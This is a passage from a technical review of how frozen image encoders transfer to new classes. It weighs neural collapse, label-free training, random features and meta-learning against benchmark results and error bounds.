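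The damage was confined to about the last third of the network's layers. Before that, features from different losses were very similar. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on each new dataset, the average accuracies for all nine losses were between 85.1 and 86.4 per cent. The choice of loss therefore matters far more when the encoder is frozen than when it is trained further.

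### Tighter clusters later in training

Hui and colleagues tested the link with collapse more directly by following one network through training. They merged eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes into "animals" and "objects" and trained a network on these two labels. They saved copies of the network during training, measured how far each copy had collapsed on its training images, and then retrained it to tell all eight classes apart. Copies that had collapsed more were less accurate after retraining. An experiment with handwritten digits, first labeled only as odd or even, gave the same result.

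This evidence is weaker for a frozen encoder than it looks. Hui and colleagues retrained the whole network and left out the linear probe results because they were much worse. The new classes were also subdivisions of the old ones, and the encoder had been trained on only two labels, which does very little to preserve the features that distinguish a cat from a horse. Later checkpoints also differ from earlier ones in more than their degree of collapse.

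Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) used many more classes in *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*. They trained a ResNet-50 on 652 ImageNet classes, mostly living things, then froze it and fitted a linear head for the other 348, which are tools, instruments and other equipment. Training for 100 passes through the data gave 55.9 per cent accuracy on the unseen classes, and training for 300 passes gave 54.4 per cent. In the longer run, accuracy on the unseen classes rose until about pass 210 and then fell, while the network kept separating the seen classes further. With 300 passes instead of 100, accuracy on the unseen classes was about two points lower for a deeper network and no lower for a shallower one.

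Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain this reversal. Separating the seen classes more helps with the unseen ones up to a threshold and hurts beyond it, and the threshold is lower when the seen and unseen classes have very different features. On this account, collapse does more harm when an encoder trained on animals is used on tools than when it is used on other animals.

### Ways to keep more

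If the last layers make the features too narrow, the simplest remedy is to use features from an earlier layer. Wang and colleagues fitted heads on each of the five stages of their network and found that accuracy on the unseen classes rose up to the fourth stage and dropped at the fifth. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, found that the best layer varied between networks. They fine-tuned six ImageNet-trained networks on 15 CIFAR-100 classes and tested every layer on five kinds of flower left out of the fine-tuning. The best layer was an early one in one network, the last one in another, and often somewhere in between. Even at the best layer, linear probes scored 67 to 90 per cent on the flowers, against 92 to 96 per cent on the seen classes, though the flowers may simply be harder to tell apart.

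Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, suggest choosing the layer in which the new classes form the tightest clusters. In their tests with two ImageNet networks, cluster tightness closely tracked probe accuracy from layer to layer. Measuring it requires labelled images of the new classes, so it can't be used to pick a layer before those classes arrive.

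Another remedy still uses the encoder's last layer but adds a projector, a small stack of extra layers between the encoder and the head, during training. The loss acts on the projector's output, which can collapse while the encoder's features keep more variety. After training, the engineer discards the projector and the head. In Wang and colleagues' test, a projector raised accuracy on the 348 unseen classes from 55.9 to 63.1 per cent. With the projector, longer training helped, and accuracy reached 64.1 per cent after 300 passes. Inserting only a normalisation step and a function that sets negative values to zero, which added some 4,000 parameters, gave 60.5 per cent.

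At least in this test, labels were useful, and the harm came from applying the loss directly to the features that the new classes had to use. Byol, a method that trains on the same images without labels, scored 62.3 per cent, compared with 54.4 for the ordinary classifier after equally long training. But Byol normally has a projector, which the ordinary classifier lacks. Byol scored only 39.0 without its projector, and a classifier with a projector scored above 62.3. In the first four stages of the network, the encoder trained with labels also did better than those trained without them.

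*No Reason for No Supervision* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2022) shows that the depth of the projector sets the balance between accuracy on seen classes and on new ones. The researchers trained encoders on ImageNet and fitted linear heads on 13 other datasets, five of which consist of classes outside the ImageNet training set, at increasing distances from it. They report transfer accuracy on a log-odds scale, where 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. Without a projector, the encoder scored 79.7 per cent on ImageNet and 0.25 on transfer. A projector with one hidden layer raised transfer to 1.15 without lowering ImageNet accuracy, which was 79.8 per cent. Three hidden layers raised transfer further, to 1.33, but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 77.5 per cent.

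Many of these encoders beat DINO, a leading label-free method, on both ImageNet and the other datasets. But the starting point of 0.25 may have been unusually low, because Sariyildiz and colleagues used cosine softmax with a temperature of 0.1, and Kornblith and colleagues had found that features transfer worse at higher temperatures. Part of the projector's gain may therefore come from offsetting harm done by the loss.

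Lowering the temperature is itself a remedy, but it reduces accuracy on the training classes. In Kornblith and colleagues' tests, lowering it from 0.08 to 0.01 raised probe accuracy on cars from 25.7 to 62.9 per cent and reduced ImageNet accuracy from 77.6 to 74.9 per cent.

Training can also include a task that requires the network to distinguish images of the same class. In half of their training tasks, Doersch and colleagues treated every image as its own class and had the network recognise altered copies of it. For prototypical networks, this raised accuracy on Omniglot's handwritten characters from 49.9 to 68.5 per cent, but on held-out ImageNet classes only from 52.5 to 53.7. With a different way of computing the normalisation statistics, the ImageNet figure fell by two points. In *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022), the network first learns without labels,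 by filling in hidden patches of images, and only then trains with labels.

The last remedy conflicts with the second view because it encourages collapse. In *Deep Neural Network Models Trained with a Fixed Random Classifier Transfer Better*, Tiomoko Ali, Michieli and colleagues (2024) fixed the head's weights from the start in the evenly spread arrangement of neural collapse and trained only the encoder. After retraining on a flower dataset, a ResNet-50 pretrained this way scored 60.3 per cent, against 38.1 for an ordinary one. It scored 40.9 against 29.1 on textures, but was slightly worse on photographs of house numbers. These results are weak evidence about frozen encoders, because the retraining changed the whole network. The ordinary network's scores are also suspiciously low. Kornblith and colleagues reached about 97 per cent on flowers when they retrained a ResNet-50 pretrained with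 the usual loss, so the fixed head may have helped mainly because the retraining worked badly.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) combines a projector with control over how far each layer collapses. It compares a network with a fixed head to one with a trainable head. Both were trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and the transfer error is averaged over eight other datasets. In the table, a lower spread means the seen classes form tighter clusters.

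| Head and layer | Spread on seen classes | Error on seen classes | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed head, encoder | 3.79 | 16.4 | 57.4 |
| Fixed head, projector | 0.09 | 13.6 | 84.4 |
| Adaptable head, encoder | 2.18 | 15.5 | 41.9 |
| Adaptable head, projector | 0.39 | 12.6 | 66.4 |

Within each network, the more collapsed layer did better on the seen classes and far worse on the other datasets. But of the two encoders, the one with tighter clusters had the lower transfer error, so the amount of collapse on seen classes is not enough to rank two encoders trained differently. The adaptable head also did better than the fixed one here, contrary to what Tiomoko Ali and colleagues found after retraining.

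Collapse also has a use in detecting images from outside the training classes. In the network with the fixed head, the collapsed projector had an average error of 69.5 per cent on this task, compared with 90.6 per cent for the encoder. A system that has to detect new classes before learning them might therefore keep both layers.

### Where the two views really conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between the two views arises because some studies measure clusters on the training classes and others on new classes. Li and colleagues measured both. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 in various ways and tested them on other datasets, including CIFAR-10. Networks with tighter clusters on CIFAR-10 transferred better, as the first view predicts. On the CIFAR-100 training classes, looser clusters went with better transfer, as the second view predicts, but only up to a point, beyond which transfer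 got worse. That point varied between experiments, and Li and colleagues found it hard to locate. Some limit is to be expected, because an encoder with random weights has very loose clusters and poor features.

Unsurprisingly, accuracy on the new classes is good when their images form tight clusters. Sariyildiz and colleagues found no strong link between cluster tightness and transfer accuracy, but they measured only the distance between images of the same class, not the distance between classes.

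The choice of new classes resolves more of the conflict. Kornblith and colleagues transferred features from ImageNet to cars and food, and Wang and colleagues transferred features from living things to tools. Galanti and colleagues' theorem covers neither case, because it assumes that seen and unseen classes come from the same population.

The shape-and-colour example has the same limitation. If the seen classes were a random sample from a population in which colour matters, some of them would differ in colour, and keeping the colour feature would help the model tell them apart. Suppose one pair of classes in ten differs mainly in colour. Sixty seen classes form 1,770 pairs, of which about 177 would need the colour feature. Five seen classes form only ten pairs, and the chance that none would need it is roughly one in three. The second view is therefore most plausible when the seen classes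 are few or come from a different theme, or when a distinction is so rare that even a large sample of classes misses it.

When the number of seen classes is fixed, the first view suggests that tighter clusters on those classes should help with new classes from the same population, and the second suggests that they should hurt. Few-shot experiments have not settled this disagreement. Tighter clusters helped in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, but *Negative Margin Matters* (Liu and colleagues, 2020) improved few-shot accuracy with a loss that made the classes less separate. The late drop in Galanti and colleagues' own experiments favours the second view, but it was small.

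The results of Doersch and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the first view. Their encoders were trained on 712 classes, more than ten times as many as Galanti and colleagues used, and still fell far short on other ImageNet classes. The unseen classes they show, such as bassoons, screws and knots, are all man-made objects, so the split may have followed themes, which would explain part of the shortfall. But the methods of training and comparing images also made a large difference with the same 712 classes. On held-out ImageNet classes, their prototypical network scored 51.7 per cent, and an ordinary classifier with a new linear head, by Tian and colleagues (2020), scored 60.1. CrossTransformers, which compare images part by part instead of reducing each to a single vector, scored 61.9, and 63.8 with the extra training task. The number of training classes evidently did not alone determine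 how well the features worked on new ones.

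## Third view: most of the transfer comes from generic features

The third view holds that the features that help with new classes are mostly ones that suit almost any image. It therefore predicts that encoders that never learned from class labels will often do nearly as well on new classes as one trained on labelled classes. Such an encoder either keeps its random starting weights or trains on images without labels, so class labels can't explain its success on new classes.

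### Random features with a good head

*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* tests a method called RanDumb, which replaces the encoder with a fixed random formula. It shrinks each photograph to 32 by 32 pixels and lists the 3,072 colour values as a vector x. It draws thousands of random vectors ω and uses cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for each as features. The dot product of the features of two images x and y approximates exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixels differ more. This lets a linear head draw curved boundaries between classes in pixel space.

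The head is a nearest-centre classifier that gives less weight to directions with a lot of within-class variation when it measures distances. It keeps a running mean for each class and a single record of how the features vary within classes.

In the main test, classes arrived one at a time and each method could use each image only once. The table compares RanDumb with the best method that kept training a network, and with joint training also limited to one pass through the data.

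| Dataset | RanDumb | Best trained method | Joint training, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.3 | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.6 | 58.9 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.6 | 26.5 | 33.0 |
| miniImageNet | 17.7 | 14.9 | 25.3 |

Much of RanDumb's accuracy comes from its classifier head. On CIFAR-100, replacing a plain nearest-centre classifier with the corrected head raised accuracy from 10.4 to 19.0 per cent on raw pixels and from 12.0 to 28.6 per cent on the random features.

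These results are weaker evidence for the third view than they seem. The rival methods saw one class at a time and each image only once, so their low scores may only reflect how badly training goes under those conditions. Even joint training reached just 33.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 in one pass. By comparison, a linear probe on Kornblith and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet encoder scored 76.9 per cent, though that encoder was trained on far more images. RanDumb also fell behind on some datasets when its rivals could store old images. With 1,000 stored images, the best rival scored 61.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. On the 200-class TinyImageNet, the best rival scored 13.3 per cent and RanDumb 11.6.

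### Where an untrained encoder is nearly enough

Random features do better on some other kinds of data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning* (Donghi, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) tested them on graphs, where the task is to classify each node using its own data and its neighbours' data. The encoder combines these through two layers of random weights. When classes arrived two at a time, the random encoder scored 64.0 per cent on CoraFull, a citation network, and 86.7 per cent on a network of Amazon products. The best methods with a trained encoder scored 40.5 and 70.5 per cent.

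Forgetting may explain those differences, but Donghi and colleagues also report scores for joint training on all the classes, which involves no forgetting. On CoraFull, a fully trained graph network reached 67.6 per cent, compared with 66.1 for a linear head on the random features. On the Amazon data, the fully trained network scored lower than the linear head, at 83.1 compared with 86.8. Training the encoder therefore gained almost nothing on these two graphs.

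Much of the random encoder's success comes from its architecture, which averages over neighbouring nodes. This helps when linked nodes tend to belong to the same class. In the Roman Empire dataset they often don't, and the same encoder scored only 34.6 per cent when classes arrived in sequence. A random encoder of a more flexible type scored 52.7 per cent.

Architecture also mattered in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), which uses data from time projection chambers, a type of particle detector. Probes on untrained encoders did substantially better than a naive classifier. Training the encoder improved results further, and helped a ResNet more than PointNet, a network designed for sets of points.

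For forecasting, a different task from classification, *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) found that a random frozen encoder could match encoders pretrained without labels. On one dataset, the prediction error at the shortest horizon was 0.373 with the random encoder and 0.391 with each of two pretrained ones. On another, one pretrained encoder did slightly better than the random one, with an error of 0.290 against 0.296.

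*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. In a sequence of tasks, random pixel features scored 45.2 per cent and learned features scored 37.6 per cent. The paper's proposed explanation is based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that a random projection with enough dimensions very probably keeps the distances between a set of points almost unchanged. Random features can therefore preserve most of the information in the input, and they don't change when new tasks arrive.

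However, a projection that preserves distances also preserves unhelpful ones. If two photographs of dogs differ more in their pixels than a photograph of a dog and one of a cat, they will still do so after the projection, and the head must separate the classes despite this. Random features should therefore work best when the raw input or the network's structure already groups the classes, as seems to be the case for handwritten digits and many graphs. For photographs, the generic features have to come from a trained encoder.

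### Training without labels

In a common form of label-free training, a program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The encoder learns to give both copies similar features and to give different photographs different features. Since this training doesn't use classes, it doesn't push the encoder to drop a distinction just because the seen classes can be told apart without it.

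In *Self-Supervised Training Enhances Online Continual Learning*, Gallardo, Hayes and Kanan (2021) compared training with and without labels on the same images. They drew between 10 and 100 ImageNet classes at random, trained a ResNet-18 on them, froze it, and fitted a linear head on all 1,000 classes. The best label-free method, SwAV, learns to assign altered copies of an image to the same cluster.

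| Classes used to train the encoder | Accuracy on all 1,000, labels used | Accuracy on all 1,000, SwAV |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 | 31.1 |
| 25 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| 50 | 34.3 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 41.6 | 44.8 |

The classes were drawn at random, so this experiment meets the strict reading of "the same distribution". At least 90 per cent of the classes in each test were unseen. The result for 10 classes held across six different sets of 10, with averages of 12.7 per cent using labels and 31.9 per cent using SwAV.

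SwAV's large lead at 10 classes is not clear evidence that labels make features too narrow, because SwAV was also far better on the 10 seen classes (91.2 per cent against 71.2). The labelled network had only about 10,000 training images and had probably overfitted them. The comparison at 100 classes is fairer, because the two encoders were about equally good on the seen classes (80.3 and 80.8 per cent). There, SwAV led by only 3.2 points on all 1,000 classes.

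Few-shot studies have found similar results. In *Self-Supervision Can Be a Good Few-Shot Learner*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2022) found that label-free training can beat labelled training under the right conditions, which they attribute to a weaker bias towards the seen classes. *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* reports that label-free training did better on the same 38,400 miniImageNet images, and suggests that this is partly because it overfits less.

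Chen, Maji and Learned-Miller (2020), in *Shot in the Dark*, found a smaller advantage from training with labels. They trained one ResNet-101 with labels and another without them on the 64 seen classes of miniImageNet, then tested both on 5-way tasks from the unseen classes. With five labelled images per class, the encoder trained with labels scored 77.6 per cent and the label-free one 77.2. With one labelled image per class, the scores were 62.7 and 57.5. Labels helped much more in a smaller network common in few-shot research, which scored 79.4 per cent with them and 68.5 without them, given five images per class. Combining the features of the two ResNet-101 encoders raised the five-image score to 81.6, so each encoder had learned something that the other lacked.

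On tieredImageNet, the label-free encoder was behind when the head had the fewest labelled images per class, but 1.3 points ahead when it had 100. The encoder's features evidently contained the necessary information, but the head needed more examples to use it.

### Spread that does no harm

Label-free training doesn't push the images of a class into a tight cluster, so the ordinary CDNV can stay large. Luthra and colleagues explain why such features can still work with a nearest-centre classifier. Suppose two class means are 10 apart, and an image's features lie 2 units from their own mean along the line towards the other. The squared distances to the two means are 4 and 64. If the features also lie 6 units off the line, the squared distances become 40 and 100. Both have grown by 36, so their difference is unchanged and the classifier makes the same decision.

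Only spread along the line between the means can cause an error, at least when the classifier knows the means exactly. The directional CDNV counts only this part:

Ṽ(i, j) = (variance of class i along the line from μ_i to μ_j) / ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²

An image is misclassified only if it strays at least half the gap along the line. The share of such images is at most 4Ṽ, by the same reasoning as for the ordinary CDNV. Luthra and colleagues prove that no smaller constant works for every distribution, although the true error is usually much lower.

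In practice, the classifier estimates the means from n labelled images per class. Errors in the estimates tilt the line that it uses, and some of the spread that was harmless then starts to matter. The theorem accounts for this. For two classes with the same total variance, and with n at least 10, it gives

error ≤ 4Ṽ + (√E₁ + √E₂ + √E₃)²

- E₁ = (4V² + V)/n, which mainly covers the tilt of the line
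- E₂ = V/n, for shifts of the halfway point along the line
- E₃ = (Θ + 2(n − 1)V²)/n³, for the squared lengths of the errors in the two means

Here Ṽ is averaged over the two directions, and V is an ordinary CDNV that sums both classes' variances instead of using only one. Θ measures how often features lie extremely far from their mean. It is the average fourth power of that distance, summed over the two classes and divided by the fourth power of the gap. With more than two classes, the bound sums the terms for all the wrong classes, as in the first view's theorem.

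### The bound in numbers

Suppose each image has 20 independent, normally distributed features with variance 1 around the class mean, and the two class means are 10 apart. The variance along the line between the means is 1, so Ṽ = 1/100 = 0.01. The total variance of each class is 20, so V = (20 + 20)/100 = 0.4. The average fourth power of the distance from the class mean is 20 × 22 = 440, so Θ = (440 + 440)/10,000 = 0.088.

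With 10 labelled images per class, E₁ is 0.104, E₂ is 0.04 and E₃ is about 0.003. The bound is 0.04 + 0.33, or about 37 per cent. With 100 labelled images per class, it is 0.04 + 0.03, or about 7 per cent. The true error is below two in a million in both cases, because normally distributed features almost never fall five standard deviations from their mean along the line.

The new bound is still much better than earlier ones. The table lists four bounds for this example, starting with two that Galanti and colleagues derived in 2021 from the ordinary CDNV. Guessing would give an error of 50 per cent.

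| Bound on the error, in per cent | 10 labelled images per class | 100 labelled images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CDNV, clusters of any shape (2021) | 352 | 323 |
| Ordinary CDNV, round clusters only (2021) | 48 | 19 |
| Directional CDNV, earlier version (2025) | 285 | 92 |
| Directional CDNV, new theorem (2026) | 37 | 7 |

Spread off the line can still cause many errors when labels are few. If the images in the example had 2,000 features instead of 20, Ṽ would still be 0.01, but V would be 40. A nearest-centre classifier would then misclassify about 26 per cent of images with one labelled image per class, 1.5 per cent with ten, and almost none with a hundred. This may help explain why the label-free encoder of Chen and colleagues overtook the other encoder only with many labelled images, though they used a linear head rather than a nearest-centre classifier.

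The theorem has a gap that the first view's theorem does not have. It starts from the directional CDNV of the new classes, which can be measured only with labelled images of them. It does not show that an encoder with a small directional CDNV on some classes will have a small one on others. The theorem can therefore be used to explain why a label-free encoder worked on one set of classes, but not to predict that it will work on the next.

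### How the features change during training

Luthra and colleagues trained encoders on miniImageNet with four label-free methods, for 1,000 passes through the data, to see whether such training reduces the directional CDNV. It fell from between about 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.125. The ordinary CDNV fell only modestly, and in some cases rose for a while. The 4Ṽ limit on the error for a pair of classes is 12 per cent when the directional CDNV is 0.03, but 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when it is 0.125. The limit is therefore useful only towards the lower end of that range.

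They also tested the theorem on encoders that other researchers had trained, using random pairs of miniImageNet classes. With a moderate number of labelled images, the bound fell below 50 per cent and followed the measured error closely. The earlier directional bound stayed above 50 per cent.

In the shape-and-colour example from the second view, suppose shape and colour are independent, and the encoder separates round from square things along nearly the same line as red from blue things. Red and blue round things would then lie at different points on the shape line, which would add to the spread of the round class. So if the directional CDNV, Ṽ, is small for both distinctions, the two lines must be almost perpendicular. If each distinction has two classes, the distance between class means is the same for both distinctions, and Ṽ is 0.01, the angle between the lines must be at least 78 degrees.

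Luthra and colleagues observed that the lines for different properties became nearly perpendicular during training without labels on artificial images whose shape, size, colour and background varied independently. One encoder could therefore keep all these properties available for later tasks.

### Familiar images

None of these tests on photographs used classes that were entirely new to the encoders. The ready-made encoders that learned from images alone had trained on ImageNet without labels, and miniImageNet is a subset of ImageNet. Two others had learned from photographs paired with text, which often names what a photograph shows. The encoders that Luthra and colleagues trained themselves had seen images of the same 100 classes they were later tested on.

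When Chen and colleagues added unlabelled images of the 20 test classes to the label-free training of the ResNet-101, accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks rose from 77.2 to 92.8 per cent. The added images included the test images themselves, so this is probably an extreme case. The extra images did not help much with classes from other datasets. Label-free features therefore suit the kinds of image used in training better than others, so they are not fully generic.

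*Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025) trained an encoder without labels on computer-generated images, with no real photographs. Compared with an encoder trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, it did 8 per cent better at telling bird species apart and 15 per cent better on flowers. On ImageNet it came within 10 per cent of the Places encoder. Scenes are poor preparation for birds and flowers, so the comparison favours the encoder trained on generated images, but the result still shows that useful features can come from images that contain no real-world classes.

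### Where the predictions differ

The third view predicts that accuracy on unseen classes can be good even when their clusters are wide, as long as little of the spread lies along the lines between class means. The first view instead attributes good accuracy to tight clusters. Galanti and colleagues' experiments fit the third view's prediction, since accuracy was well above chance on unseen classes that had not collapsed, but they did not measure the directional CDNV.

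The views also differ on whether features need labels from the seen classes to transfer. If they do, training without those labels should sharply reduce accuracy on unseen classes. Accuracy did not drop sharply in Gallardo and colleagues' 100-class experiment, and it barely dropped in Chen and colleagues' ResNet-101 with five labelled images. In Ren and colleagues' test on miniImageNet, however, an untrained encoder, whose features are random, did only slightly better than guessing. For photographs, the evidence for the third view therefore comes mainly from label-free training.

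A third difference concerns why more seen classes help. In the first view, each labelled class is a data point, while in the third, much of the benefit should come from more, and more varied, images. The accuracy of SwAV, which learns without labels, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes rose from 31.1 to 44.8 per cent as the number of classes in its training images grew from 10 to 100. Some of the improvement attributed to additional labelled classes in the first view may therefore come from their images.

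## Whether the encoder must be trained for new classes

An ordinary classifier is trained on many classes with hundreds of examples of each, but a few-shot test applies its encoder to a few new classes with very few examples. In the late 2010s, most few-shot researchers therefore trained the network on small tasks that imitate the test, which is called meta-learning. If meta-learning is necessary, the first view is wrong that training an ordinary classifier on many classes is enough.

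### Practising on small tasks

Meta-learning divides training into episodes. In a 5-way 1-shot episode, the network receives one labelled image from each of five seen classes drawn at random (the support set) and has to classify other images of the same classes (the query set). Its errors on the query images determine how the encoder's weights change, and the next episode uses a new draw of classes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used 60,000 such episodes, with 16 query images per class, to compare methods in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*.

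A prototypical network uses the nearest-centre rule inside each episode, with the centres μ_c taken from the support set, and turns distances into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − μ_c‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖f(x) − μ_j‖²)

For example, if there are two classes and a query image lies at a squared distance of 1 from the right centre and 3 from the wrong one, the right class gets a probability of 88 per cent. Training raises this probability by moving the image's features closer to the right centre relative to the wrong one. Training thus uses the same head as later classification, and the encoder stays frozen when new classes arrive.

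MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, instead looks for starting weights θ from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. In each episode, an inner loop adapts the weights to the support set:

θ′ = θ − α·∇L_support(θ)

Here L is the loss and α the step size. An outer loop then changes the starting weights to lower the loss of the adapted network on the query images:

θ ← θ − η·∇_θ L_query(θ′)

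In practice the inner loop takes several steps, and the outer loop adds up the losses from several tasks. The starting weights needn't work well on any task before adaptation, as long as they do afterward. For new classes, MAML runs the inner loop on their labelled images and updates the whole network, including the encoder.

The 64 seen classes of miniImageNet can form more than 7.6 million different sets of five, so a network rarely trains on the same set twice. But every set comes from the same 64 classes, and an encoder can still become too specialised in them.

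### How ordinary classifiers caught up

In early comparisons, meta-learning looked far better than training an ordinary classifier. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, the published scores for small four-layer networks were 68.2 per cent for prototypical networks, 63.2 for MAML and 51.0 for an ordinary classifier. Chen, Wang and colleagues pointed out that the ordinary classifier had been trained without data augmentation (random changes to the images, such as cropping and flipping). In their own tests, augmentation raised its score from 54.5 to 62.5 per cent, about the same as MAML's 62.7. A version of the classifier with a head based on cosine similarity scored 66.4, above the 64.2 they measured for a prototypical network trained on 5-way episodes.

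With a deeper network, ResNet-18, the ordinary classifier scored 74.3 per cent, the prototypical network 73.7 and MAML 65.7. But meta-learning still did better in some tests. With one labelled image per class, the prototypical network scored 54.2 per cent and the ordinary classifier 51.8. On a dataset of 200 bird species, split at random, the prototypical network led by 73.0 to 65.5 per cent with one image per class and by 86.6 to 82.9 with five.

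On Omniglot, Chen, Wang and colleagues also got a 1-shot score of 94.9 per cent from an ordinary classifier, much better than the 52.5 per cent that Ren and colleagues had reported. A prototypical network scored 98.0 per cent. The reason for the improvement is uncertain because the set-ups differ, but Chen, Wang and colleagues used held-out classes to decide when to stop training, which was after only five passes through the data.

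*A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019) trained a large ordinary classifier and then fine-tuned all its weights on the labelled images of each new task. With five images per class, the fine-tuned classifier scored 78.2 per cent on miniImageNet, close to the 78.6 per cent of MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learning method that fits a linear classifier in each episode. With one image per class, it scored 57.7 per cent, below MetaOptNet's 62.6 per cent.

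A second version scored 65.7 per cent with one image, higher than any earlier method. But it used the unlabelled test images, by training the network to make confident predictions on them. This is reasonable if the images arrive in a batch, but most of the rival methods did not have access to them. This version was also slow, taking 20.8 seconds per task, compared with 0.07 for a prototypical network.

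Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested a frozen encoder most directly, in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*. They trained a 12-layer ResNet as an ordinary classifier, froze it, and fitted a linear head (logistic regression) for each new task. This method scored 62.0 per cent with one image per class and 79.6 per cent with five, about the same as MetaOptNet with the same type of encoder. On tieredImageNet, it scored about three points higher than MetaOptNet in both tests.

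Much of the accuracy came from the head. In the 5-shot test on miniImageNet, a nearest-neighbour head, which gives an image the class of the closest labelled example, scored 70.0 per cent, while logistic regression on the same frozen encoder scored 78.3. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length and adding altered copies of the labelled images accounted for the rest. Some early ordinary classifiers may therefore have had better encoders than their scores suggested.

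Tian and colleagues gained another two to three points on miniImageNet from self-distillation, in which a second network of the same design trains on both the true labels and the first network's predicted probabilities. They suggest that these probabilities help by showing which classes resemble each other, for instance that a goat is more like a horse than an aeroplane.

They also suggest why ordinary training works so well. The classes in few-shot benchmarks don't overlap, so the small tasks can be merged into one large task in which the network must distinguish all the seen classes from one another. When they replaced this task with separate heads on a shared encoder, 1-shot accuracy fell from 62.0 to 58.5 per cent.

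### The benchmark scores

Galanti and colleagues collected published scores on three datasets and added their own. Each cell in this selection gives the accuracy on 5-way tasks with one and with five labelled images per class. The fourth row is from Dhillon and colleagues, the next two are from Tian and colleagues, and the last is Galanti and colleagues' best version.

| Training and head | Encoder | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS | FC-100 |
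|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 4 layers | 48.7 / 63.1 | 58.9 / 71.5 | – |
| Prototypical network | small convolutional | 49.4 / 68.2 | 55.5 / 72.0 | 35.3 / 48.6 |
| MetaOptNet | ResNet-12 | 62.6 / 78.6 | 72.0 / 84.2 | 41.1 / 55.3 |
| Ordinary, fine-tuned with test images | wide ResNet | 65.7 / 78.4 | 76.6 / 85.8 | 43.2 / 57.6 |
| Ordinary, frozen, logistic regression | ResNet-12 | 62.0 / 79.6 | 71.5 / 86.0 | 42.6 / 59.1 |
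| Same, with self-distillation | ResNet-12 | 64.8 / 82.1 | 73.9 / 86.9 | 44.6 / 60.9 |
| Ordinary, frozen, ridge regression | wide ResNet | 61.3 / 74.7 | 72.4 / 82.9 | 45.8 / 56.9 |

The first two rows make meta-learning look worse than it is because their encoders are much smaller. With a ResNet-12, prototypical networks scored 72.2 and 83.5 per cent on CIFAR-FS, close to the ordinary frozen encoder. On FC-100, where the classes are split by theme, they scored only 37.5 and 52.5 per cent, well below the frozen encoder. Galanti and colleagues say they scored lower than Tian and colleagues because they used ridge regression for the head.

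### Same encoder, same head

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*. They used different methods to train ResNet-12 encoders on miniImageNet's seen classes, then tested each encoder with the same set of heads and fine-tuning methods.

| How the encoder was trained | 1-shot, frozen, nearest centre | 5-shot, frozen, nearest centre | 5-shot, whole network fine-tuned |
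|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 55.8 | 70.1 | 76.2 |
| Prototypical network | 60.3 | 75.0 | 79.6 |
| MetaOptNet | 60.8 | 77.7 | 81.4 |
| Ordinary classifier | 62.9 | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| Ordinary classifier, then episodes | 64.9 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| IER, an elaborate method without episodes | 66.5 | 82.8 | 84.0 |

The prototypical network's encoder was trained with a nearest-centre head, yet it did worse with that head than the ordinary classifier's encoder. This is strong evidence that training on episodes isn't necessary on miniImageNet. Fine-tuning the whole network (last column) raised the ordinary encoder's score by less than one point, so keeping it frozen made little difference. The encoders trained only on episodes gained about four to six points from fine-tuning, though the way MAML normalises features may have inflated its gain.

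Luo and colleagues then tested whether one can choose the training method and the head separately, by combining 25 trained encoders with various heads and fine-tuning methods on nine datasets outside ImageNet. The encoders ranked in the same order whichever head they used, within the margin of error. If an encoder had to be trained with its eventual head, it should have ranked higher when paired with that head. A small exception is that MetaOptNet's encoder overtakes the ordinary one on miniImageNet after fine-tuning. The study left out methods that learn components besides the encoder during the episodes.

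### Rapid learning or feature reuse

MAML seems to be the clearest case for practising adaptation during training, since its purpose is to prepare the network to change. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested whether the encoder changes much when the network adapts to a new task. They trained a four-layer network with MAML, then froze some layers during the inner loop at test time. On miniImageNet, freezing all four layers and adapting only the head lowered 1-shot accuracy from 46.9 to 46.3 per cent and 5-shot accuracy from 63.1 to 61.0 per cent.

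They also compared each layer's outputs before and after adaptation, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical outputs. The encoder's four layers scored above 0.9, and the head scored below 0.5. The encoder was therefore mostly reusing features it already had, as early as 10,000 steps into training.

Raghu and colleagues then removed the inner loop from the encoder during training as well. This method, ANIL, scored 46.7 and 61.5 per cent on miniImageNet, close to full MAML, and did slightly better than MAML on Omniglot. Each training step was 1.7 times as fast.

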